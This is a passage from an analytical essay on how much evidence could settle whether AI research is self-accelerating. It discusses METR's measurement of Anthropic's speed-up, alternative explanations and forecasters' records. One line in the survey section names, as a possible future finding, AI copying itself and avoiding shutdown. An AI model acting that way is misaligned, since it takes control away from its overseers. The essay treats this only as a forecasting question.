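Whether growth would actually reach infinity makes little difference to these results. Ord shows that it can do so in a finite time only if the generation time, the time taken by one pass around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. In the artificial stream, the doubling that begins at month 36 would take 12 days, so some physical limit would probably slow growth before then. But if capability instead doubles every two months from month 20 onwards, the expected evidence against the original exponential after 24 months is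 still 83 bits. Growth could also follow Ord's equation from the first section, under which the pace itself grows exponentially. If the pace starts at nearly the same level as before and rises by 2.5% a month, the priors reach even odds at months 18, 22 and 24.

| Change to the example | Expected bits after 24 months | One in a hundred | One in a million | One in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
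| None | 85 | month 17 | month 20 | month 22 |
| Double-exponential growth | 43 | month 18 | month 22 | month 24 |
| Errors with a correlation of 0.53 | 34 | month 19 | month 23 | month 25 |
| Exponential with a refitted slope | 12 | month 22 | month 26 | month 29 |
| Doublings shorten by 5%, not 10% | 12 | month 22 | month 27 | month 30 |
| Rival with a one-off rise in pace | 1 | month 30 | month 33 | month 35 |

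Each row changes one thing, and combining the changes has a larger effect. With both the weaker feedback and the one-off rise, someone with the one-in-a-million prior has to wait until after month 50. Every row also assumes that growth continues on the same path for long enough. If growth reached a ceiling at month 24, some of these disputes would remain unresolved.

### A measure that might be meaningless

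In all these variants, the expected evidence keeps growing as long as the curve continues. It stops growing if there is a fixed chance that the measure is unrelated to AI capability. For example, laboratories might have trained their models on the test questions, or the scale might stretch at the top. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) questions how useful one prominent measure is.

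Call this chance q. Let a be the probability of the observed record if the measure works and self-acceleration is true, and b its probability if the measure works and self-acceleration is false. A meaningless measure produces the record with some probability m either way. The likelihood ratio is then

((1 − q)a + qm) / ((1 − q)b + qm)

Even if b is practically zero, the denominator is at least qm. If a meaningless measure is as likely to produce such a record as real self-acceleration is, then m equals a and the ratio can't exceed 1/q.

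With a 1% chance that the measure is meaningless, the cap is 100 to 1, or 6.6 bits. The observer who starts at 20% can reach 96%, but the one who starts at one in a million can't get above about one in 10,000, however long the record. This second observer ends up almost certain that the measure is meaningless. The two observers' forecasts of future measurements still merge, but the observers disagree about what the measurements mean.

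The cap is higher if a meaningless measure would rarely show self-acceleration falsely. If it did so only a thousandth as readily, the cap would be about 99,000 to 1, still too low for a prior of one in a million. Adding data from a different source can raise the cap, unlike adding more from the same source. If three measures each have an independent 1% chance of being meaningless, their caps multiply to a million to one.

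Additional evidence that seems to support a hypothesis can make it less probable. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) considers witnesses who pick a suspect out of a police line-up. In a fair line-up, a witness picks the suspect 52% of the time if the suspect is guilty and 13% of the time if not. But there is a 1% chance that the line-up is biased, and then every witness picks the suspect with probability 90%, guilty or not. If the prior probability of guilt is 50%, it peaks at about 94% after three unanimous witnesses and then falls, because each further identification makes a biased line-up a better explanation. A capability measure could behave in the same way if it is more likely to produce wildly rising scores when it is broken than when AI is really accelerating. Beyond some point, a steeper curve would then lower a careful observer's probability of self-acceleration.

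## What measurements of AI progress can and cannot decide

The panels in the earlier sections were imaginary. Real evidence about the pace of AI research comes from a few models and from benchmarks that go out of date, and companies keep much of it secret. The most detailed measurement so far is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased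 models. METR dated each model by the day most employees could use it, which put internal and public models on the same timeline.

METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). This interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The range of 1.1 to 2.9 in the first section comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

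The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals. Most of the team settled on a factor of about two but said that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thinks that other factors mattered more in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated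 as very loose evidence.

METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic's redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers speed up. According to Bot Mutiny, the company also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose future access if it criticized redactions.

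The merging theorem assumes that both observers see the same data. Because of the redactions, METR and Anthropic's researchers have seen evidence that the public can't, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that their forecasts and the public's will converge. The public sees METR's verdict instead, and the strength of that evidence depends on how likely METR would have been to reach the same verdict if the pace had not changed.

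Public and private records of AI progress can differ. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

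### From a speed-up to a likelihood ratio

METR's estimated speed-up of 1.9 favours "faster" over "same pace" by about four standard deviations. Speed-ups multiply, so we work with natural logarithms, which put "same pace" at ln 1 = 0 and the estimate at ln 1.9 = 0.64. The 95% interval, from 1.5 to 2.8, is 0.62 wide on this scale. For a bell curve, a 95% interval spans 3.92 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.16, or a quarter of the estimate's distance from zero.

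A bell curve is e^(z²/2) times as high at its centre as z standard deviations away. With z = 4.03, the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting speed-up over "same pace" is about 3,400 to 1, or nearly twelve bits. This is the upper limit for this curve, because no other speed-up fits better. If "faster" means any speed-up factor from one to four, with probability spread evenly on the log scale, the ratio is about 1,000 to 1.

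The ratio also depends on the far tail of the curve, which a 95% interval barely constrains. The interval is lopsided even on a log scale, and using only its shorter lower side would give a ratio of more than a million to one. The choice of analysis affects the ratio more. If we treat the range from 1.1 to 2.9 as the 95% interval, the standard deviation rises to 0.25 and the best-case ratio falls to about 30 to 1, or five bits. An estimate of 1.4 with the original standard deviation would give only 9 to 1.

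Someone who was 99% sure that the pace had not changed would raise their probability of "faster" to 97% if the evidence favoured it by 3,400 to 1, but only to 23% if the evidence favoured it by 30 to 1. So published figures alone don't settle even this question for a determined sceptic, though most people would now accept that Anthropic has sped up.

### A one-off rise fits just as well

A one-time speed-up from training models to reason is a stronger alternative to self-acceleration than an unchanged pace is. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a page begun in 2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that the Epoch index for OpenAI's models began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but showed a similar one in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up once, by a factor of about two. Nobody attributed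 OpenAI's speed-up to AI coding agents, because the agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's speed-up might also have come from training models to reason, a year later.

METR's confidence about training compute doesn't rule out this explanation, because a better training method can raise the pace without faster growth in compute. METR's 80% guess counts against it, but the evidence for that guess is mostly redacted.

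The headline figure can do little to separate the two hypotheses. Suppose capability used to double every six months. Under a one-off rise, the pace jumps to 1.9 times its old value and stays there. Under self-acceleration, the pace jumps to about 1.6 times its old value and then climbs, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last.

| Pace relative to the old trend | One-off rise | Self-acceleration |
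|---|---|---|
| Average over the first year | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| At the end of the first year | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Average over the second year | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| At the end of the second year | 1.9 | 4.6 |

During the first year, the two curves are never more than a fifth of a doubling apart. Monthly measurements with the same errors as in the artificial stream would give only about two thirds of a bit of evidence for telling them apart, even if nobody could adjust either curve to fit the data.

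The growth equation from the first section explains the similarity. A sudden increase in research effort raises the growth rate by an amount that depends on λ, the return to effort. Whether growth then speeds up or slows down also depends on β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find. The effect of β appears only as the software improves.

For an observer who already thought a one-off rise fairly likely, METR's result is therefore weak evidence of self-acceleration. Suppose that, if self-acceleration is false, the observer gives a 70% chance to "same pace" and a 30% chance to a one-off rise of about this size. METR's figure practically eliminates "same pace" but fits the other two hypotheses equally well. The likelihood ratio for self-acceleration is then

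1 / (0.3 + 0.7/3,400) ≈ 3.3

which is 1.7 bits. Using 30 to 1 instead of 3,400 to 1 lowers it only to 3.1. Someone who started at 20% moves to about 45%, and someone who started at one in a million moves to about three in a million. If OpenAI's earlier break had already persuaded the observer to give a one-off rise 60%, the ratio would be 1.7.

More detailed data can help distinguish between explanations of rising scores. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that results from public models alone could also fit a different explanation, that scores jumped once with Claude Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, and otherwise rose at the old rate. He argues that results from unreleased models rule this out. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

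dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, used Claude to redraw METR's graph and found that a jump with Mythos also fits quite well if the slope afterwards is 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump alone does not fit. The internal data thus favour a lasting change of pace over a single leap in scores, but a lasting change is exactly what a one-off rise in pace predicts.

### Time horizons

METR also tracks each model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On METR's earlier plot, the time horizon doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated the plot on 20 November with far longer tasks and some that are more open-ended,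 and found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially.

People who doubt self-acceleration expect steady exponential growth, but a short stretch of it is only weak evidence for their view. The artificial stream also began with a doubling time of four months, and its first year supplied only about one bit of evidence. METR's change of tasks makes the old and new time horizons harder to compare.

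Models have improved mainly on tasks with checkable answers, which much of research lacks. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If this kind of judgment limits AI research, time horizons could grow very quickly without making research much faster.

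An earlier dispute about time horizons was over whether the trend curves upward. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that it is unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a superexponential fit to METR's measurements. Such fits are fragile because small errors in the early data become large errors in the forecast. Suppose twelve models are released at even intervals over two years, each measured with an error of half a doubling. If we fit a straight line and extend it for two more years, the errors make the forecast uncertain by about 0.7 doublings (one standard deviation). If we fit a curve instead, the uncertainty is 3.6 doublings, or a factor of twelve in either direction.

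One of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, replied that the data hardly distinguish an exponential from a superexponential, and that their case for a superexponential is mainly conceptual. They think people have general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, that let them carry out projects of any length. An AI that acquired these skills would need little further improvement to go from month-long projects to year-long ones. Hilton doubts that such skills exist in the required form.

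METR measures a model's time horizon by how often the model succeeds, not by whether it beats people. A model that fails at more than half of very long tasks has a finite time horizon, even if people fail at them more often. This is an objection to the argument another participant thought was best, that an AI better than people at everything should have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential trend never reaches.

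This dispute is about whether time horizons would grow superexponentially even without feedback from AI speeding up AI research. Hilton's 5% is therefore not a prior for self-acceleration, and someone can accept it while thinking self-acceleration likely. But if the forecasters are right about general skills, superexponential growth in time horizons would be weak evidence of feedback, since they expect that growth even without it.

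### How strong is the feedback loop?

Researchers can also estimate the strength of the loop directly. Earlier sections gave estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI, and a wide range from 0.4 to 3.6. These seem to favour self-acceleration under the simplest model, which requires only that r exceed 1. If researchers and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the computing power stays fixed, effort grows only as the square root of software quality and r must exceed 2.

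All three central estimates lie between the two thresholds. If we again spread the probability evenly on a log scale over the wide range, raising the threshold from 1 to 2 lowers the chance of self-acceleration from 58% to 27%.

Eth and Davidson describe a way around the limit on experiments. Better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient, so the same computers can run more of them. If software that is twice as good allows twice as many useful experiments, the threshold falls back to 1. Measuring how many more useful experiments the same computers can run with better software would therefore be more informative than a slightly more precise estimate of r.

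Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's result how much AI must be helping researchers. Progress in capability comes from both more computing power and better algorithms. If algorithms used to supply half of the progress, they must now improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If they supplied two thirds, they must improve two and a half times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a factor of two to three.

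She then assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally in the search for better algorithms. On that assumption, speeding up the search two to three times with labour alone takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Because researchers are using up the easy ideas sooner, she raises the figure to about ten. This is close to the factor of 12 in Anthropic's staff polls, though she stresses the uncertainty. If the acceleration compounds, her naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

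The estimate of current help is plausible, but the extrapolation needs more support. Her assumption that labour and experiments matter equally also raises the threshold for r to 2. With r at 1.2 and a fixed supply of useful experiments, progress would accelerate only if each doubling of software quality more than tripled the amount of research labour. This might happen for a while. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson 2026) notes that a moderate recent rise in the Epoch index came with a big increase in AI research labour.

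Davidson divides the loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed. He also thinks METR's results rule out the strong view about the second stage, that faster growth in labour makes little difference unless computing power also grows faster. A shortage of computing power could still appear later, which he always considered more plausible than the strong view.

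He thinks the third stage is a little stronger too, because reinforcement learning made progress easier for a given amount of effort. That inference is less secure, since one unusually productive method doesn't show that the next will be as productive. Overall, he updates strongly towards AI research being fully automated soon, but only moderately towards self-acceleration, which he says "could go either way".

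Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is more sceptical. He agrees that AI is helping to improve itself, but calculates that this feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarizes Naam's reasons: AI can automate only short pieces of research, its returns diminish, faster progress requires exponentially more money and computing power, and there is no sign yet of acceleration. Naam wrote this in September, and METR's report has since undermined the last reason, though the other three still stand.

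Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated while each unit of it has become more expensive. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. In the growth equation, this means β is positive, which both sides can accept. Self-acceleration fails only if β is large enough compared with λ.

We can compare Naam's estimate with others by converting each to a gain, the further improvement that an improvement causes, as a fraction of the original. A loop sustains itself when the gain is 1. Below that, an initial improvement causes a shrinking series of others, and the total is 1/(1 − gain) times the original. If the loop must be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, as Naam estimates, the gain is now between 0.1 and 0.2, and the loop adds 11% to 25% to the progress that would happen without it.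 Cunningham and colleagues' estimates, 9% per index point against a required 15%, imply a gain of 0.6, which would multiply progress by 2.5.

METR's figures give another rough estimate if we assume that the pace has settled at its new level. If the pace rose by a factor of 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.18 times its old value. The loop then multiplies the pace by 1.6, which corresponds to a gain of 0.38. A speed-up of 1.4 implies a gain of 0.23, just above Naam's range. The extremes of 1.1 and 2.9 imply gains of 0.07 and 0.52.

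This calculation can't refute self-acceleration, because a settled pace always implies a gain below 1. But it suggests that people who think self-acceleration is false should expect a stronger loop than Naam does, unless AI has caused only a temporary surge.

### What each side rules out

With bell-curve errors, none of these models makes any single measurement impossible. But each of them gives some results a very low probability.

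Cotra's compounding extrapolation practically rules out another year at the present pace. Suppose METR repeated its study in October 2027. In the table's example, self-acceleration predicts an average speed-up of 3.2 for the second year, and a one-off rise predicts 1.9. If the errors were as small as METR's published interval implies, finding 1.9 again would favour the one-off rise by about 240 to 1, and finding 3.2 would favour self-acceleration by the same factor. If the errors were as large as the wider range implies, the ratio would be only 10 to 1. A sceptic could also explain 3.2 by a second one-off rise, but would need a reason to expect two in a row.

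If the gain is at most 0.2, as Naam estimates, his model implies that AI can't permanently raise the pace of progress by more than 25%, as long as outside inputs keep growing at their old rates. Several years at twice the old pace, mostly thanks to AI, would therefore refute his estimate, even if progress never accelerated again. nostalgebraist's explanation relies on the switch to reasoning models, which a company can make only once, so a second doubling of Anthropic's pace without another new training method would count heavily against it.

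A simple test for the dispute about time horizons is whether the doubling time shrinks. Under one version of the superexponential forecast, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so six more doublings would reduce the doubling time from four months to about 2.1 months. If it is still four months by then, that version is wrong.

Some forecasts are compatible with almost any measurement we could make now. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects AIs that are good at AI research to compress the progress between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which took OpenAI about six years, into one year. A year of slower progress would refute this only if such AIs already existed. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs of such contributions.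 Anyone who expects self-acceleration to begin only with full automation can therefore accept that today's rise is a one-off without much lowering the probability they give to self-acceleration.

Testing these predictions also requires data on inputs, because AI companies keep adding computers and staff. Progress might speed up because of those additions or slow down because of a chip shortage. To tell whether inputs explain a change in pace, an evaluator has to know how much computing power goes into capabilities research. The cancelled check at Anthropic would have shown this, among other things.

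Benchmark results become biased towards the sceptics' view as scores approach their ceiling. According to Bot Mutiny, METR warns that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which means the best models already answer most of the questions correctly. Scores then can't rise much further, even if the models improve faster than ever. A second-year figure of 1.9 from saturated tests would be much weaker evidence against self-acceleration than 240 to 1.

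## What surveys and forecasting records show about actual priors

The closest thing to a survey of priors on self-acceleration is a pilot study that METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published in August 2025. The 20% figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite comes from this study. Its participants were eight experts and ten superforecasters, people with top accuracy records in forecasting competitions, mostly on geopolitics. All the experts had some experience forecasting AI trends, and five had a relevant advanced degree or had done machine learning research.

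The main question was about effective compute. Growth in effective compute between two models is the factor by which developers would have had to increase computing power to match the newer model using the older model's algorithms. A threefold acceleration happens if, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute grows by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. Because no single benchmark can compare models so far apart, the definition uses a hypothetical panel of experts who judge each model's economic value.

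The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%, neither of which is near zero. Someone who starts at 8% needs only 3.5 bits of evidence to reach even odds.

The participants also estimated how various hypothetical test results would change their forecasts. If AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would be 20.5% and 18%. The superforecasters' odds would rise by a factor of 2.5 (1.3 bits), while the experts' would hardly change. Success at day-long research tasks would move neither group much, since many participants already expected it by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would consider a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

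The experts may have moved so little because they already expected AI to manage the month-long projects. Their numbers are consistent with this. For any coherent person, the probability that AI manages the projects and progress accelerates can't exceed the probability that progress accelerates. So someone who moves from 8% to 18% can put the probability that AI manages the projects at no more than 8/18, or 44%, while someone who moves from 20% to 20.5% can put it as high as 98%. The experts' numbers would also fit people who think that such an AI would make little difference to the pace of progress.

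These medians come from very small groups, and a couple of different recruits could have changed them noticeably. METR calls the results only suggestive and warns that some of the aggregates are fragile, because participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. The convergence is also hypothetical, since the superforecasters were only predicting how they would react to a clear result. When a real result arrives, they may find faults in the test that the hypothetical version didn't have.

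### Why similar updates can leave a tiny probability tiny

The groups disagreed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. The pilot asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median probabilities were above 18% for all four, and the superforecasters' were below 0.5%. Both groups gave much higher probabilities when asked to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The relative increases were similar, but the gap between the groups remained.

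Two people's probabilities can move further apart even when both respond equally to the same evidence. Suppose one person starts at 18% and another at 0.5%, and both learn something with a likelihood ratio of 3. This triples each person's odds, so the first rises to 40% and the second to 1.5%. The gap grows from 17.5 percentage points to about 38, but in log odds it stays at 5.4 bits.

The participants' written reasons suggest that the two groups differed in more than their priors. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence (AGI) and expected AGI to change energy use massively. Superforecasters were split on whether the acceleration implied AGI, and they doubted that AGI would change energy use that much, citing physical barriers and human intervention. So the two groups would assign different likelihood ratios to a confirmed acceleration, and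 someone could fully accept self-acceleration while still giving its supposed consequences a tiny probability.

### Months of argument

The pilot's participants only imagined new evidence, but the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether real arguments change minds. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 experts and superforecasters forecast threats to humanity and paid them for persuading one another. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave human extinction by 2100 a 6% chance, the median superforecaster gave it 1%, and few people changed their minds.

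Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the participants' persistent disagreement would be puzzling if they were Bayesians methodically weighing evidence about the distant future, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, with little risk of soon being proved wrong. Participants who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried the others were.

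The tournament doesn't test the merging theorem, because the theorem is about a growing record of observations, and four months of debate in 2022 added few about the year 2100. Some participants also blamed the format, describing slow exchanges of written comments, hasty notes from teammates and loyalty to one's own team. According to one reader of the results, about half of the experts dropped out.

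A smaller project in 2023 avoided some of these problems. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited eleven people who were worried about an AI catastrophe and eleven sceptics, mostly superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, arguing and talking on video calls, and each side learned to summarize the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap in log-odds shrank from 8.4 bits to 7.7. This overstates the effect of the arguments, because several of the worried participants attributed their change to the attention AI began to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

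Both groups expected AI to become highly capable by 2100. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by then was 90%, slightly higher than the worried group's 88%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. A person who gives catastrophe a 0.1% probability may therefore give fast AI progress a probability well above zero.

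The two sides also searched for questions whose answers, due by 2030, would bring them closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

Bayes' rule makes large expected reductions in disagreement hard to find. Before learning an answer, a Bayesian must expect their posterior to equal their prior on average. In one of the institute's worked examples, a worried participant at 25% would fall to 6.2% if an event with a 20% chance happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. In another, a sceptic at 1% would rise to 3.37% if an event with the same chance happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. Suppose that both examples concern the same event. The gap between the two people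 would shrink from 24 points to under 3 if it happened and widen to 29 if it didn't, so the expected gap is still 24 points.

If two people agree on how likely each answer to a question is, they cannot expect learning the answer to reduce the average gap between their opinions. They can expect the gap to shrink only if they disagree about what the data will show. The observers in the merging theorem disagree in this way, and each expects the other's opinion to move toward their own.

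### Forecasts that events have tested

Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 questions, including four about AI. MATH tests competition mathematics, MMLU covers dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY tests comprehension of long texts. The table gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

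| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1, or six bits. But all four depend on the general pace of AI progress, so their combined evidence is closer to the one or two bits that each result provides alone.

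The experts' advantage did not hold across the full set of questions, on which they were about as accurate as the superforecasters. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters predicted $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. A general optimism about technology would explain the experts' record on both AI and hydrogen.

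Participants' short-range accuracy was also no guide to whose long-range views to trust, since its correlations with their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

Forecasters kept underestimating AI after the tournament. In 2025 the institute set up a standing panel that answers new questions every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from the panel's 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but AI reached 94% in September 2026.

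The panel's fourth survey, in late 2025, focused on AI's role in AI research. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best model would solve 14% of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%, though the set was small and this meant solving five of its fifteen problems.

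Todd (2026) compared forecasts by several groups, and his own, with eighteen months of AI progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the source of the FrontierMath result. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months tended to take six to eighteen months. Todd had predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026.

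The largest errors were in mathematics. In a survey of more than a thousand AI researchers in December 2024, the median date for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize, was about 2054. Todd gave it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. A quarter of the institute's panel had put the chance that AI would solve one by 2040, or substantially help to, below 30%, and another quarter had put it above 81%.

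Underestimating the pace of progress is different from underestimating self-acceleration. Todd blames many of his errors on doubting that the faster trend that began in 2024 would last. He often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress stayed on the new one. Someone who extended the new exponential would have avoided much of the error without giving self-acceleration any weight. However, Todd also thinks he allowed too little for further acceleration.

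Another group did much better on benchmarks. Epoch AI analysed 421 people's forecasts for 2025 from a survey by the AI Digest, which recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and for a benchmark of AI research tasks (1.1, against 1.13). But they greatly underestimated the annual revenue of three leading AI companies, forecasting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

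Within this group, people who expected such machines by 2030 predicted the year's benchmark scores about as accurately as people who expected them later. The scores therefore gave little reason to switch from one view to the other.

### The same people, asked again

We need repeated forecasts from the same people to see whether they change their minds. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts from 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in the summer of 2025 and again in April or May 2026. They divided their probability among ten levels of impact that AI might have on society by 2040. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

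The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. This roughly halved the gap between the groups, as we would expect if shared data were slowly bringing them together. But about 74% of people stayed within one level of their first forecast. During these nine months of rapid progress, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

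We can't tell from these figures whether the participants updated too little. A Bayesian who had expected the year's progress should hardly change their forecast, and the question is about AI's impact on society, which can lag far behind its capabilities. But some of the progress did exceed expectations. In the same survey, experts and superforecasters predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would manage tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability. Before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes.

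Parry, Williams and colleagues used a more informative design in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 77 superforecasters and specialists to predict the result of a randomized trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory biology, then recorded how the same people revised their views on biological risk after learning the result. A study of self-acceleration could do the same with the next measurement of AI progress. It could ask people beforehand how probable each result is if self-acceleration is true and if it is false, then compare their actual updates with what Bayes' rule implies.

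### What a stated 0% can mean

Some skilled forecasters give probabilities of zero or near zero. In the persuasion tournament, between 3% and 6% of the answers to the main extinction questions were exactly 0%, and most of those came from superforecasters. The median superforecaster gave a one-in-a-million probability that AI would cause extinction before the end of 2030. These answers concern extinction, so they don't show that anyone gives zero probability to self-accelerating AI research.

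A reported 0% might be a dogmatic prior or a small number rounded down. Someone who rounds to whole percentages writes 0% for anything below half a percent. No amount of evidence can raise a prior of exactly zero, but a prior just under half a percent reaches even odds after 7.6 bits of evidence, which the artificial stream supplied within a year and a half.

Small stated probabilities also depend on how the question is asked. When the institute asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, and gave them examples of rare events, their estimates were about six orders of magnitude lower. That difference is twenty bits, which is as much evidence as the observer with the one-in-a-million prior needs to reach even odds. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, expected a weaker effect among the tournament's participants, since experts mostly had settled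 views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Even if their estimates shifted by only three orders of magnitude, the difference would still be ten bits.

A forecaster can also give a positive answer while assigning zero probability to self-acceleration. The pilot's question about a threefold acceleration doesn't mention the cause, so a forecaster who considers only exponential curves could answer 8%, thinking of a one-off jump to a steeper exponential or a surge in spending on chips. And if ten people have a median of 8%, four of them may have said zero.

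Survey answers sometimes aren't the forecasters' own probabilities. The institute's panel gave an average of 23% to a "rapid" scenario for AI progress by 2030, but the question asked what percentage of panelists would choose that description in 2030. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate but expected a fifth of the panel to call it rapid should have answered 20%.

Follow-up questions could separate some of these cases. We could ask a forecaster who says 0% what probability they would give after fifteen consecutive annual reports that doublings were getting shorter. Someone who holds a true zero and always updates by conditioning must again say 0%. If the forecaster says 90%, the original answer may have been a positive number rounded to zero, or it may have been a true zero that they would abandon after such a record, a change that Bayes' rule alone cannot produce.

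## Ways to revise a prior that Bayes' rule cannot move

Abandoning a prior of zero violates Bayes' rule, but it is not necessarily a mistake. Philosophers, statisticians and economists have developed several rules for replacing a prior, which differ in the conditions under which the observer abandons the old prior and in how the observer chooses a new one.

### Uncertain evidence

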